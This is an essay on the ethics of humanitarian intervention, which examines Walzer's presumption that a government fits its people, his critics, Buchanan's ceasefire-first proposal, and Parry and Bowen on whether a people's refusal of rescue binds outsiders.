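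Perhaps Walzer needs both reasons. Ignorance would explain why foreigners have to presume anything, and respect would explain why they must presume in the community's favour. Courts seem to work this way. Judges need a presumption because they do not yet know who is guilty, and they presume innocence because they think it terrible to punish an innocent person. But the presumption ends once the evidence proves the defendant guilty, even though a value determined its direction. If Walzer's presumption works like the courts', it too would end when foreigners learned that a government did not fit its people. To maintain his position in the last row of the table, he needs respect for something that survives the loss of fit. He does say that foreigners must respect the community and its internal life, and a people's internal life includes its quarrel with its government.

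The word "fit" is a further difficulty. Beitz observes that Walzer first uses it for something outsiders must presume, then for the standard of legitimacy itself, and later for a fact that may hold even when a state is "objectively illegitimate". Beitz says he is not sure he has understood Walzer correctly, because "legitimacy" appears to have only one sense in the essay, so that outsiders seem to be presuming that the state is actually legitimate.

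If Beitz is right, outsiders' ignorance shields very few tyrannies from intervention. By Walzer's own standard, an undemocratic government is illegitimate, and foreigners can usually tell whether a government is undemocratic. They could therefore rebut the presumption that a government fits its people without any special knowledge of the country's loyalties and resentments.

Walzer's view is easier to defend if foreigners must presume only "a 'fit' of some sort", as he puts it at one point. A foreigner who knows that a country is a dictatorship may still not know whether the dictatorship suits its people's habits and beliefs. But this looser fit is so vague that it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. McMahan adds that a state may act for one group of its citizens while systematically subordinating another. The government might then fit only the first group, and a foreigner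 who presumed that it fitted "the people" would be taking that group's side.

In *Nation and Universe*, Walzer (1989) later based non-intervention more clearly on respect. Someone struck by how different other peoples are may conclude that their troubles are none of his business, and stay out by default. But Walzer says that non-intervention can also have a "positive foundation" in tolerance and mutual respect. He holds that anyone who values self-determination has to defend it even while believing that people will often choose badly. He would oppose self-determination in a particular case only if the choices were sure, or virtually sure, to violate critically important moral principles. Foreigners' knowledge therefore still matters to him, but mainly for identifying these exceptions.

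Mueller thinks Walzer could omit what he calls the epistemic argument and rest the presumption on respect for self-determination, which Mueller considers the more important argument. Walzer would then not have to show that foreigners are always ignorant, but he would have to explain why self-determination deserves so much respect when its results are brutal.

Benbaji (2009), in *Walzer and the Moral Standing of States*, reports that Beitz concedes that none of the critics had thought enough about this question. Beitz's own answer is that people identify with their political culture, even an objectionable one, and are invested in pursuits that outside interference may disrupt. He values self-determination for what it does for individuals, and he thinks Walzer gives too much weight to cultural identity. If Beitz is right, foreigners would have to find out how strongly a people identifies with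 its institutions, and how much an intervention would disrupt, before judging how much respect those institutions deserve.

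## The critics' view: ignorance is a reason to find out, not a reason to stay out

Two other American philosophers, Richard Wasserstrom and Gerald Doppelt, joined Beitz and Luban in attacking *Just and Unjust Wars* between 1978 and 1980. As Walzer understands them, all four hold that a government with no moral claim on its own people's allegiance has no standing among other states either. A foreign official who accepts this view has to find out whether a government fits its people, rather than presume that it does.

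### Control without consent

A government's survival does not show that its people accept it. Wasserstrom, whom Walzer quotes, thought it "surprisingly unrealistic" to suppose that a modern state needs its citizens' genuine consent to control them. A state with informers in every office, and a say in who gets a flat or a job, can keep order among people who would be glad to see it go. Wasserstrom and Doppelt also complained that Walzer had adopted Thomas Hobbes's view that any government that controls its people is legitimate. Walzer replies that, in a sense, he has. He thinks other states must respect the borders and sovereignty of such a government, though he does not recommend Hobbes's argument to its subjects.

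Luban (1980), in *The Romance of the Nation State*, attacks the idea that people and government form a union. He calls the nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict, turmoil, violence and repression. A government fits its people, he writes, "the way the sole of a boot fits a human face", because after long enough the dents match the sole. Suppose the subjects of a dictatorship have learned over forty years to avoid politics and praise the leader. A visitor will find their habits well suited to their government, but he can't tell from this whether the habits produced the government or the government produced the habits. If he takes the match as a sign of legitimacy, he will judge most favourably the dictators who have repressed their people hardest and longest.

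Walzer replies to Wasserstrom that if he is "unrealistic", so were the Sandinistas, because they believed Somoza could not control Nicaraguans who actively opposed him. They were right about Somoza, but his fall is weak evidence about the dictators who have survived revolts. Walzer's argument against Doppelt, that soldiers and policemen will not fight for long without some social support, is a better answer to Wasserstrom.

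Wasserstrom and Walzer can both be right, because a regime may need the support of some people without needing the consent of most. Suppose a dictatorship of 10 million people has 200,000 soldiers and policemen, each with four relatives living on his pay. If all these people back the regime, it has a million supporters. That is only a tenth of the population, but it may be enough if they hold nearly all the weapons and come mostly from one favoured region. A foreigner who sees the army stay loyal can therefore infer that the regime has a base, but not how large it is or what everyone else thinks.

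Walzer concedes that the support sustaining a government may be "ignorant, passive, bewildered", or mere reluctance to change, but he says no foreigner can rightly override it. Bewildered support is poor evidence that a government suits its people, so he is relying here on their right to decide.

Doppelt asked why foreigners should respect the outcome of a civil war. If the outcome reflects only the balance of military strength inside the country, he saw no more reason to call it self-determination than to deny that name to an outcome in which foreign troops played some part. Walzer answers that local armies need local support, and that foreign troops are more irrelevant than any local factor because their strength depends on the history and government of their own country. This is a good answer, since the size of a rebel army is some evidence of what Nicaraguans want and the size of the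 American army is not. But it counts only against a foreign power using its strength to decide who wins. The power might use its strength for something else, such as making it safe for people to say what they want.

### What foreigners can see without knowing the country

In some cases foreigners already know most of what they need to know. In *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, the legal philosopher Fernando Tesón (2001) divides the argument for intervention into the judgement that people are suffering a grave injustice and the judgement that foreigners may use force to end it. His examples of injustice include genocide, mass murder, widespread torture and the complete collapse of social order. He says that most opponents of intervention agree that these things are abhorrent and dispute only whether foreigners may act. He hopes he does not need "deep studies in comparative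 ethics and religion" to know that no moral system tolerates them.

Tesón is describing agreement about morality, but in such cases people often agree about the main facts too. Foreigners can recognise a mass grave without understanding local loyalties. They can be deceived about a particular atrocity, since governments hide atrocities and rebels sometimes invent them, but they can usually learn the truth from witnesses, pathologists and satellite photographs without direct experience of the country's political life.

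Walzer would accept much of this, because he already lifts his presumption when a government massacres, enslaves or expels its people. He and Tesón differ over a regime that tortures widely but does none of these. They are closer on milder tyrannies, because Tesón reserves force for cases "beyond the pale" and thinks it may be wrong to invade many states that liberals have good reason to object to. His argument therefore does little to show that foreigners know enough to overthrow an ordinary dictatorship.

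Even in the gravest cases, Tesón permits intervention only if the victims welcome it, which evidence of mass killing does not establish by itself. He tells democratic leaders to make sure of this beforehand. He thinks the evidence supports presuming that victims of serious oppression want outside help, and he names Grenada, Haiti, Kosovo and Rwanda as places where they apparently did. The victims' support is easier to establish than a whole nation's, because it doesn't depend on the wishes of a majority that may be helping to persecute them. The presumption is very plausible for people who are about to be murdered, but less plausible as the oppression becomes milder. For example, a journalist who has lost her job because of censorship may have more to fear from an invasion than from the censors.

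### Why ignorance favours neither side

In cases of ordinary oppression, foreigners may not know whether the people would welcome them. The critics can still object that ignorance by itself is no reason either to act or to abstain. The right choice for an official depends on how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be.

Suppose an intervention does 1 unit of good if the people welcome it and 3 units of harm if they do not, while staying out counts as zero. If *p* is the chance that they welcome it, the expected result of intervening is

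*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

The expected net benefit of intervening is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. An official who puts *p* at 50% should expect to do 1 unit of net harm, so he stays out.

If the outsider could learn for certain, before deciding, whether the people would welcome him, he would go in when they would and stay at home otherwise. They would welcome him half the time, and he would do 1 unit of good each time he went in, so his expected result would rise from 0 to 0.5. He would then intervene in half the cases where he used to abstain. Only ignorance kept him out of those cases, so for him better knowledge justifies more intervention.

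Different figures give a different lesson:

| Good done if welcome | Harm done if not | Chance of welcome | Best choice on the estimate alone | Best choice with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% | Stay out (0) | Go in half the time (0.5) |
| 1 | 3 | 80% | Go in (0.2) | Go in 80% of the time (0.8) |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | Go in (1) | Go in half the time (1.5) |

The official in the last row is exactly as ignorant as the one in the first, but he should intervene because success would do more good than failure would do harm. With better knowledge, he and the official in the middle row would intervene less often. Better knowledge always improves the expected result, but it reduces intervention by people who would otherwise have guessed in favor of it and increases intervention by those who would have guessed against it.

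A defender of the argument from ignorance can fairly reply that the first row is the realistic one, since a war fought on behalf of people who do not want it is a disaster. That would justify putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene. But the reason would be the harm that unwelcome wars do, so it would be weaker against less harmful measures, such as a travel ban on a dictator's ministers.

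An inquiry also has to be fairly accurate to be worth making. Suppose the official in the first row can order a study that is right 80% of the time, whatever the truth is. If it indicates a welcome, the chance of one rises to 80% and he should go in, expecting a gain of 0.2. He will get that result half the time, so the study is worth 0.1 units, a fifth of the value of perfect information. A study that is right 75% of the time or less is worth nothing, because no result would make going in the better choice. An official told to "find out" can therefore reasonably ask how to do so and how reliable the answer would be.

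The critics can also question whether staying out amounts to having no effect. Beitz called it an "evident falsity" that states are relatively self-enclosed arenas of political development. Walzer thinks it is evidently true, and he cites Cuba since 1960 and Iran since its revolution as countries whose own politics changed their direction. Both men may be describing the same countries accurately. Cubans made their own revolution, but foreign trade, loans and weapons have still affected how they live under the government it produced. A foreign power that sells tanks to a dictator is already affecting his people's lives, even if it declines to intervene against him. Its ignorance of what they want is as much a reason to doubt the sales as an invasion.

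### Intervening in order to find out

Foreigners may be unable to learn what people want while a dictator is listening. The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2013), in *The Ethics of Revolution and Its Implications for the Ethics of Intervention*, argues that a revolution makes this harder, because both sides start to coerce the same people in what he calls a spiral of coercion. The regime increases the penalties for joining the revolt, and the revolutionary leaders, who need large numbers to win, respond by increasing the penalties for not joining.

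The spiral makes a crowd less informative than Mill supposed. Mill took a people's readiness to face danger as the best sign of what it wanted, but a villager may carry a rifle for the rebels because they threatened his family. Sutton (2015), in *The Potential Benefits of Early, Neutral Intervention in Revolutions*, reports Buchanan's further point that rebel leaders can win recruits with made-up stories of atrocities. Apparent support for a foreign rescue is suspect for the same reasons.

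Buchanan proposes that foreigners first impose a ceasefire and physically separate the two sides. They would then ask the population about the revolution, when people risk little or nothing by answering honestly, and use what they learn to decide whether to support it. As Sutton explains, Buchanan thinks this avoids unjustified paternalism, which is interfering with people against their will for their own good, because the intervener does not substitute its own judgement about who should win for the people's. Buchanan also wants the intervention to come early, before the spiral of coercion has made the rebels brutal.

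The obvious objection is that the first stage assumes what is in doubt, because foreign troops who force two armies apart are already intervening. If outsiders may not intervene until they know that the people would welcome it, they may not begin the first stage. Greene's Haitian would probably have fought Marines who came to hold a ceasefire line. The ceasefire may also favour one side. Sutton mentions reducing the regime's military capability as one way to protect civilians, and a regime that was about to win would be unlikely to see that as neutral.

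With the earlier numbers, suppose that a ceasefire does no harm if the people welcome foreign help and 1 unit of harm if they do not. Suppose also that it reveals which is the case, and that the foreigners leave if they learn they are unwelcome. The plan then gains 1 unit with probability *p* and loses 1 unit otherwise, so the expected result is 2*p* − 1. It is worth trying whenever *p* is above 50%, whereas an immediate full intervention required 75%. On these assumptions, Buchanan's proposal lowers the standard that outsiders must meet before they send troops, but does not remove it. The standard would be lower still if the ceasefire saved many lives, or if a people who would hate a foreign conquest would welcome a truce. It would be higher if the foreigners were likely to stay even after learning they were unwelcome.

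Massimo Renzo, a philosopher at King's College London, thinks self-determination constrains intervention more tightly than Buchanan allows. Weltman (2019), in *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels*, recounts Renzo's example of a pacifist controlled by a hypnotist. A rescuer could free the pacifist by killing the hypnotist. But if the pacifist had said beforehand that he would not want this, the rescuer would violate his self-determination while restoring it. Similarly, a people that cannot speak freely may still have reasons to refuse foreign troops who offer to secure that freedom.

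The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply on Buchanan's behalf, that when tyranny makes a right to self-determination impossible to exercise, the right is merely latent, and outsiders do not violate it by making its exercise possible. This will not satisfy anyone who sides with the pacifist. Weltman answers more practically that foreigners seldom know a group's past wishes, or what it would want now, as well as they can know a person's. In 1960, for instance, the president and vice-president of Cyprus signed a treaty that authorised other countries to intervene there. It is doubtful that the two men spoke for today's Cypriots, and disputable whether Greek and Turkish Cypriots are one people or two.

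Weltman uses these doubts to defend Buchanan, but they also make the second stage harder. If foreigners polled the whole of Cyprus about the Turkish presence there, the Greek Cypriot majority would decide the result. If they polled the two communities separately, they might get opposite answers. Even if the poll were free and honest, they would have to decide whose opinion to count before asking anyone.

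NATO's intervention in Kosovo is Sutton's test of whether the first stage can work. Late in 1998 the alliance tried to impose a ceasefire between Serbian forces and the Kosovo Liberation Army, which was fighting for independence, but could not enforce the ceasefire. It then called both sides to Rambouillet in France and threatened force if either refused a plan for Kosovo's autonomy. When the Serbs kept refusing, it bombed Serbia for eleven weeks. Nobody had made it safe for the people of Kosovo to say what they wanted. Sutton puts the violent deaths in Kosovo at about 2,500 before the bombing and about 10,000 by the end of it, most of them Albanian civilians killed by Serbs.

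Sutton concludes that interveners must be willing to risk their own soldiers and to stay for as long as a ceasefire requires. The case shows how a limited first stage can grow into a war without the second stage ever taking place. It does not show that Buchanan's plan fails when carried out properly, because NATO departed from it almost at once. Judgments of the intervention also depend heavily on whom one asks. Sutton says that it would count as a failure by most measures, while Tesón lists it among the interventions that the victims seem to have welcomed.

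### A firm rule for biased judges

Defenders of non-intervention can argue that foreigners err in a predictable direction, which is a better answer than repeating that they are ignorant. Walzer asked his critics who would make the crucial calculations, and answered that in practice the officials of foreign states would. These officials often serve their own country's interests, and they may be too confident in their judgement of another country's. An investor who hopes to build hotels in Havana is likewise not well placed to judge whether Cubans want the Americans to come.

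This would change what the official should do. Suppose that in countries where officials put the chance of a welcome at 80%, the people welcome them only 60% of the time. With the original stakes of 1 and 3, an official who trusts his estimate expects each intervention to do 0.2 units of good, but on average it does 0.6 units of harm. A firm rule against intervening would produce zero, so he would do better to follow it, even though he expects to do more good by intervening. If his 80% estimate were accurate, he would lose 0.2 units of expected good each time he followed the rule.

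In *In Defense of Insurrection/Intervention Asymmetry*, published in the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy*, Rocheleau (2022) argues that overthrowing an undemocratic government is a just cause for revolution by its own people but not for foreign intervention. One of his reasons is that interveners have a limited ability to judge whether an intervention for democracy would be valid. He also cites intervention's high costs, low likelihood of success and effects on the international system, and concludes that the presumption against intervention should be stronger than the one against revolution.

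The logical objection does not apply to Rocheleau's argument, because he does not rely on ignorance alone. The more harm an intervention would do, the more likely it must be that the community would welcome it, and poor judgement makes an intervener less likely to be able to show that this standard has been met. His opponent Ned Dobos also thinks that interveners may face stricter limits than rebels, but according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he would base the difference only on prudence or on what a government owes its own citizens. Rocheleau's reasons support a demanding standard more clearly than they support ruling out democratisation altogether. To rule it out, he would need to show that outsiders who believe they have met the standard are usually wrong.

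The evidence for such a bias is suggestive. Weltman recalls that the American government misjudged how Iraqis would feel about an invasion. Renzo, in *Revolution and Intervention*, warns that states are prone to use a permission to intervene as an excuse for pursuing their own interests, and that international enforcement is too weak to stop them. He gives this as a reason for caution about writing the permission into law. His point concerns pretexts rather than mistakes, since a government that lies about its motives may know what the people want. A firm rule could still help by making the lie less useful.

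Tesón denied that the danger of pretexts was serious. In November 2001 he wrote that about twelve years of humanitarian interventions had not led governments to intervene more often for selfish reasons. Less than two years later the United States invaded Iraq. Buchanan notes that some supporters defended the invasion as forcible democratisation, so it did not matter to them that Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction.

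The critics' best reply is that officials with a known bias should correct for it, not necessarily be banned from intervening. If their estimates run 20 points too high, they could wait until they are 95% sure instead of 75%. But a firm rule leaves less room for argument than a correction applied by the same overconfident officials, each of whom would have reasons to think his own case is the exception.

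Self-interest can also bias governments against intervening. Tesón points out that intervention is burdensome, so governments always have a reason to avoid it. At Srebrenica in July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces overran a town that the United Nations had promised to protect, in front of 300 Dutch peacekeepers, and killed almost all of the 7,000 to 8,000 men and boys they captured. By Tesón's account, the United Nations commander ignored the peacekeepers' repeated warnings and vetoed the air strikes they asked for until the last minute. Tesón blames the commander's belief in non-intervention, but this explanation is partly a guess about what the commander had learned in his training. Walzer's own rule would have allowed a rescue there.

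The argument from bias is strongest when a powerful state would gain from the fall of an ordinary dictatorship. It is much weaker when strangers are being massacred and nobody abroad would profit from saving them. It also applies less to people who have no stake in the country, so a government that accepts the argument could submit its estimate to them and intervene only if they agreed.

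## The view that a people's consent counts even when outsiders know best

A government that corrected for its biases might form an accurate idea of what would be best for another country. Several philosophers think it could still be wrong for that government to intervene if the inhabitants refused its help.

### Consent as evidence and consent as a decision

Under what Parry calls the consent requirement, an intervention is justified only if the people subjected to it agree, or at least do not refuse. Part of the requirement's value is practical. According to a British peacekeeping manual he quotes, success is not realistic without the consent of most local people and their leaders. Consent is also evidence that an intervention would help the inhabitants, because they know the local facts and are likely to judge well. But Parry thinks the main reason for the requirement is that the decision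 belongs to the people whose lives it affects.

Parry isolates this last reason with the example of Vicky, who refuses to let Robert defend her against Angie, because she is unlikely to fight Robert off and has no special knowledge of whether the rescue would work. Vicky may be a pacifist, want to deal with Angie herself, or have a troubled history with Robert. Parry thinks Robert must respect her choice in any of these cases, because it is her life.

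Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, describes a similar case. An attacker has a 99% chance of paralysing a woman from the waist down unless a passer-by shoots him. The shot has a 5% chance of leaving her without the use of an arm, and she refuses it. A rescuer who cared only about how she fared would shoot. Bowen thinks shooting would wrong her, even if it did not wrong the attacker.

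These verdicts are intuitions, and some people will be less sure of them when the victim is about to die. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, makes them easier to accept by pointing out that not every refusal has to bind a rescuer. One might hold that a refusal does not count if its reasons are immoral, unimportant or silly. A refusal must also be free and informed, which is hard to establish in a dictatorship.

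A people can object to an intervention as a group, but Parry notes that its members also have their own claims, particularly if the intervention would endanger them. An invader could not dismiss these claims by showing that the population was too divided to count as one people.

### The Swedish chemical

Walzer imagines an Algerian regime that allows no civil or political liberties, returns women to their traditional subordination, and has a new elite that represses anyone who challenges it. He then imagines a chemical in the country's water that would turn Algerians into social democrats and erase their own political and religious culture from their minds. He designed the example to leave out the harms and risks of war.

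A Swedish official planning a real intervention would have many doubts. Walzer removes almost all of them by stipulation:

| What the official might doubt | What Walzer stipulates |
|---|---|
| Whether the plan would work | The chemical changes every Algerian, rulers included |
| Whether Algerians could run a democracy | It gives them the knowledge, the capacity and the will |
| Whether they would resent the change | They have no sense of loss |
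| Whether the new government would be better | Swedish social democracy is far better |
| Whether the present regime is really Algerian | It has deep roots in the country's history and culture |

His objection to using the chemical therefore cannot rest on doubt about the result. Nor does he think the regime has some merit that Swedes have overlooked.

He leaves open how many Algerians support the regime, since nobody has tested its popularity democratically. The reason he gives for his verdict, that Algerian religion and politics are values for the Algerians, does not mention the level of support. If the verdict did depend on it, a good opinion poll might overturn the verdict. He admits that giving a people the right to a state that violates its rights may seem paradoxical, but he answers that, in the case as he describes it, this is the only kind of state Algerians are likely to call their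 own.

### Changing institutions without changing minds

Someone might share Walzer's verdict without caring about self-determination, because drugging people to change their beliefs is wrong anyway. It still seems badly wrong if an Algerian feminist invents the chemical and pours it into the reservoir herself, although no foreigner is involved. It would also be wrong for a Swede to slip the chemical into a single Algerian tourist's coffee, although this would not change Algeria's politics. Walzer's example therefore shows that good results do not justify everything, but it is poor evidence that peoples have a right to govern themselves.

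A better test would change Algeria's institutions without changing Algerians' minds. Suppose Sweden can disable every weapon in Algeria without hurting anyone. It dismisses the generals, installs a constitution like its own and sends Swedish judges to enforce it. Algerians keep their religion, opinions and memories. They elect a parliament and may criticise the constitution freely, but they cannot repeal it.

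Many people would object to this too. Renzo similarly thinks we would condemn colonial rule even if the colonial power respected and protected its subjects' basic human rights. He explains this by their right to political self-determination, which such rule violates. Walzer's objection to rescuing the Sandinistas in 1978 was also about who would shape Nicaragua's institutions, not about changing what Nicaraguans believed.

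The new version loses one of Walzer's stipulations. Algerians who remember governing themselves would probably resent the Swedish judges, and a critic could say that this resentment is the only thing wrong with having them. We can partly remove the resentment by supposing that most Algerians would get used to the judges within a year and be happier than before. Anyone who still objects to the judges must have a reason other than how Algerians will feel.

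The objection is weaker if Algerians can repeal the constitution by a simple majority the next day. They would start with a constitution Sweden chose, but they would decide how much of it to keep. This suggests that much of what is wrong with the unrepealable constitution is that foreigners make the final decision. It also means that an outsider who removes a dictator and lets the inhabitants decide what comes next is less open to the objection than one who stays to run the country.

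### Control over a shared political life

One value-based ground for objecting to the Swedish constitution is that a people should control its own political life. McMahan separates three notions of self-determination, and his distinctions make it easier to say what Algerians would lose:

- A group has **statehood** if it has a state of its own.
- It has **internal control** if it effectively controls the parts of its collective life that are essential to its identity and flourishing.
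- It has **democracy** if all its members can take part in governing.

McMahan thinks a group's right to self-determination is primarily a right to internal control, which does not obviously include a right to democracy. He regards statehood as mainly a means to that control.

Under the Swedish constitution, Algeria would still have a state and its people would have more democracy than before, but they would lose internal control over the most important rules. The Swedes could reply that the generals held nearly all of this control, so an ordinary Algerian gives up very little and gains a vote. McMahan's own view that internal control is largely nominal under a tyranny supports this reply. Someone who objects to the constitution must think either that such control is still worth something to the generals' subjects, or that outsiders must respect it even when exchanging it for a vote would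 leave those subjects better off.

Once the chemical has worked, Algerians seem to have more self-determination than they started with, because they have their own state, govern themselves without Swedish judges and live in a democracy. If outsiders ought to produce as much self-determination as they can, using the chemical looks like a good idea. To condemn it on grounds of self-determination, one must hold that outsiders should honour the political life a people now has, and may not override it to give the people more control later. Renzo mentions this view but thinks it has limits. If oppression has left the members of a community unable to act together politically, he says, there is no exercise of self-determination to honour, and the value of self-determination becomes a reason to intervene. Interveners would still have to respect the community's past decisions and what it would agree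 to given its values and commitments (its hypothetical consent).

Walzer would probably see more political life in his imaginary Algeria than Renzo's argument allows. If it had a democratic movement, that movement would have to win support and make compromises, and it would have changed by the time it won. Walzer thinks this process has value even when it is not pretty, and that members lose something when foreigners cut it short, because both taking part and the resulting government are valuable to them.

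Control also matters more for some groups than for others. McMahan says that self-determination is in no way desirable for left-handed people as a group, or for everyone who visited the local record shop yesterday. Its importance depends on how the members are united, for example by a culture or by political ideals, and on whether they want to live together. A state may contain two communities that share no political ideals and do not want to live together. McMahan imagines the Alphas and the Betas, who live intermingled and are fighting for control of the same territory. The Alphas want to absorb the Betas or make them second-class citizens, while the Betas would respect the Alphas' culture. Each community has a stronger claim to self-determination than the two together, and helping the Betas might give both communities more self-determination. Respect for self-determination would then not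 clearly require outsiders to stay away.

### Equal standing and attachment

Another ground for non-intervention is that outsiders should treat a country's members as equals who can govern themselves. Swedes would be outraged if Algerians put a chemical in Stockholm's water to make everyone devout, however certain the Algerians were that devout people live better. The Swedes in Walzer's example are right about which government is better, but adults do not usually lose authority over their own affairs by being wrong about them. Walzer says that protecting communities from intervention only if their struggles had a correct or approved outcome would be like protecting only individuals who had reached certain opinions.

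A people's consent can matter even if control over their own affairs has no value in itself. Sweden might insult Algerians by managing their affairs for a month, even if it then left and they had no wish to govern themselves during that month. This objection to intervention is weaker where a government mistreats some of its own people. If Algerian law makes women obey their husbands, a Swede could say that she is treating Algerian women as equals by helping them change it. Her argument would be much stronger if the women wanted her help than if they refused it.

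People may also be attached to their institutions because those institutions are their own. According to McMahan, members of a cultural community feel pride in its achievements and shame at its failures, and outsiders' respect for the community affects their self-esteem. A foreign constitution could be better than their own and still give them nothing to be proud of. Unlike a claim to equal standing, attachment varies with how people feel. A population that despised all its institutions would have little attachment for outsiders to respect, though it might still have a claim to decide what replaced them.

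The chemical would destroy the Algerians' attachment to their old religion and politics along with everything else, so afterwards no Algerian would miss them. If attachment matters only because people suffer when they lose what they love, then it gives the Swedes no reason to hold back. But a widower may refuse a drug that would make him forget his wife, even though he knows he would not miss her after taking it, because he cares about remembering her as well as about avoiding grief. Algerians could care about their way of life in the same way, and attachment supports Walzer's verdict only if they do.

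### Four captives who refuse rescue

The main objection to letting a people refuse intervention comes from the philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman. In Parry's version of their example, a kidnapper is torturing five members of a religious group. Rachel can save all five by shooting him, but she cannot save only some of them. Four of them are deeply committed to nonviolence and tell her not to shoot, but the fifth wants her to.

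Most people think that Rachel may shoot. Altman and Wellman argue that this is because a group lacks the "normative dominion" over its members that would let a majority leave one of them without protection for his basic rights. Adding more captives who refuse does not seem to change the answer, or at least it would take a great many. If all of them refused, perhaps she should not shoot, but no real population is unanimous. Parry reports that the philosopher Helen Frowe concludes from such cases that consent should not be a separate condition for intervention.

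This objection would make outsiders' ignorance central again. As Renzo sets it out, a people's refusal can still be evidence that an intervention is too risky or that the inhabitants would resist it, but its role is "purely epistemic". An outsider who already knew the risks would learn nothing more from it.

The example also raises a problem for Walzer's Algeria case, where women who want equal rights are in the position of the fifth captive. It is hard to see why other Algerians' attachment to the regime should decide whether anyone may protect these women. McMahan adds that a government that harms some of its citizens is not a single self harming itself, so it cannot claim the freedom that people have to run their own lives badly. He still accepts that there are some wrongs outsiders may not stop. For example, a parent may be within her rights in punishing a child somewhat too harshly,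 and neighbours may intervene only once the punishment passes a further limit.

### Parry's reply

Parry agrees that Rachel may shoot, but he thinks the four refusals still matter. In his view, people control whether others may appeal to their good to justify an action, so a rescuer may not count a refused benefit as a reason for harming anybody else. This is why Robert may not shoot Angie. She has no complaint against being shot, but only the good it would do Vicky could justify it, and Vicky has refused that good. Rachel can still appeal to the good of the captive who wants to be saved, which is enough to justify shooting a torturer.

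The refusals make a difference when rescue would endanger an innocent person. In Parry's next version, Rachel has only a grenade, which might injure a bystander named Billy. Suppose that rescue is worth 1 unit to each captive, and that she may throw the grenade only if the benefits she is allowed to count exceed the expected harm to Billy. The number of captives who must agree then depends on the danger to him:

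| Expected harm to Billy | Captives who must agree |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.5 units | 1 |
| 2 units | 3 |
| 4.5 units | All 5 |

In the last row, one captive's refusal prevents the rescue of four others who want it, which looks like the dominion that Altman and Wellman rejected. Parry accepts this result and calls it "somewhat startling". It is less startling if we imagine that there had been only four captives from the start. Their good would have been worth 4 units, and Rachel could not have imposed 4.5 units of harm on Billy for their sake. The captive who refuses leaves the others with the same claim they would have had without him. Parry also argues, against a possible objection, that he does not owe it to them to consent.

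Bowen applies a similar argument to people whom an intervention would itself endanger. If they refuse it, their benefit no longer helps justify the intervention, but their right not to be put at risk still counts against it. Suppose an intervention would bring each of 100 people 10 units of benefit and expose each to a risk worth 3. If 60 refuse, the intervener can count 400 units of benefit to the other 40 against 180 units of risk to those who refused, so the intervention is permissible even though a majority refused. If 80 refuse, the benefit is 200 units and the risk is 240, so it is impermissible. An outsider who treated consent only as evidence, and who knew these numbers for certain, would expect a net gain of 700 units and intervene in both cases.

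This is a good answer to the claim that consent doesn't matter in itself, but it covers less than Walzer wants. If one Algerian welcomed the bloodless Swedish constitution and everyone else refused it, her benefit would count, and since nobody would be in physical danger, there might be nothing to weigh against it. Parry says his reply makes no appeal to communal self-determination. To condemn the constitution, one would have to add that the other Algerians lose something important when foreigners take control of their political life, even if nobody gets hurt.

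Renzo says that American health and criminal justice policies regularly violate the basic rights of many vulnerable citizens. He still thinks it would be wrong for Canada to send its army to change them, even if some of the victims would prefer that to continuing to take part in American politics. The example is imperfect because a Canadian invasion would also be a military catastrophe. But many people would presumably object even if Canada could change American health law without violence.

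Renzo holds that a people's right to decide is a weighty reason against intervention, but that stronger reasons can defeat it. Interveners may have to sacrifice more to avoid overriding this right, for example by making concessions to the oppressors that they would not otherwise owe. If they do override it, they may owe an apology or compensation. Sweden would therefore have a much stronger case for protecting Algerian women from torture than for giving them a fairer law of inheritance. Even if it intervened to stop torture, Sweden might owe something to the Algerians who had no part in the torture and had honest reasons for wanting Sweden to stay out.

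## Can outsiders learn whether a people accepts its government?

If a people's agreement matters, a foreign government needs a way to find out whether it has that agreement. Parry takes two obstacles from Buchanan. People living under repression may have no way to tell foreigners what they think. What they do say may not be valid consent or refusal if they formed the view under censorship or stated it out of fear.

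### People who cannot answer and people who have been misled

Large populations normally express their will through elections, referendums and public consultations, but these are hardly ever held on whether foreigners should invade. A massacre may be over before anyone could organise a survey. Repressive governments also stop their citizens from speaking, and citizens who could debate and vote freely would probably not need a rescue. If interveners had to wait for explicit consent, a dictator could make any rescue wrong by cutting the telephone lines. The philosopher Cécile Fabre, whom Parry quotes, adds that many victims are very young children, or adults whose hardship leaves them unable to make themselves heard.

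Parry explains validity by comparing a people to a medical patient. A patient's refusal may not bind her doctor if it rests on a false belief or if someone is threatening her. Similarly, people who read only censored news may not know how many of their neighbours the government has killed, or what the foreigners are planning. Threats from the government or the rebels can distort their answers too, as in Buchanan's spiral of coercion.

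Ideology is a harder case. Parry imagines North Koreans who overwhelmingly refuse rescue because they believe the Kim family has a divine right to rule. He doubts that this refusal could by itself make intervention wrong. But he recognizes that it is disrespectful to tell oppressed people they are not competent to decide about their own lives, even if leaving them to suffer may be more disrespectful.

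If foreigners could discount every refusal that rests on beliefs they reject, the consent requirement would forbid very little. Sweden could dismiss the Algerians in Walzer's example because it does not share their religion. A better test is whether people would change their minds if they learned facts that they themselves consider relevant. A North Korean who refuses rescue because he has heard that South Koreans are starving might well change his mind, while an Algerian who already knows how Swedes live and still prefers his own country's ways would not. But to apply this test, an outsider has to know which facts people consider relevant, which requires some understanding of their values as well as knowing whether they say they want intervention.

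Some critics conclude that the consent requirement is unworkable and that interveners should ask only whether they would do good. Parry is less pessimistic, because smartphones help outsiders reach people directly, and outsiders have time to investigate when abuses have gone on for years. The second point is awkward for the argument from ignorance, which is mainly used against intervening in long-standing, ordinary oppression, where foreigners have the most time to learn.

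### Stand-ins for a people's consent

When interveners cannot get explicit and valid consent, Parry suggests that they approximate it by consulting stand-ins, such as a representative sample of the population, members of its diaspora, or people elsewhere who have lived through similar abuses and a foreign intervention. The choice involves a trade-off, because people who closely resemble the population are likely to share its fears and get the same censored news, while people who can speak freely often differ from it in other ways.

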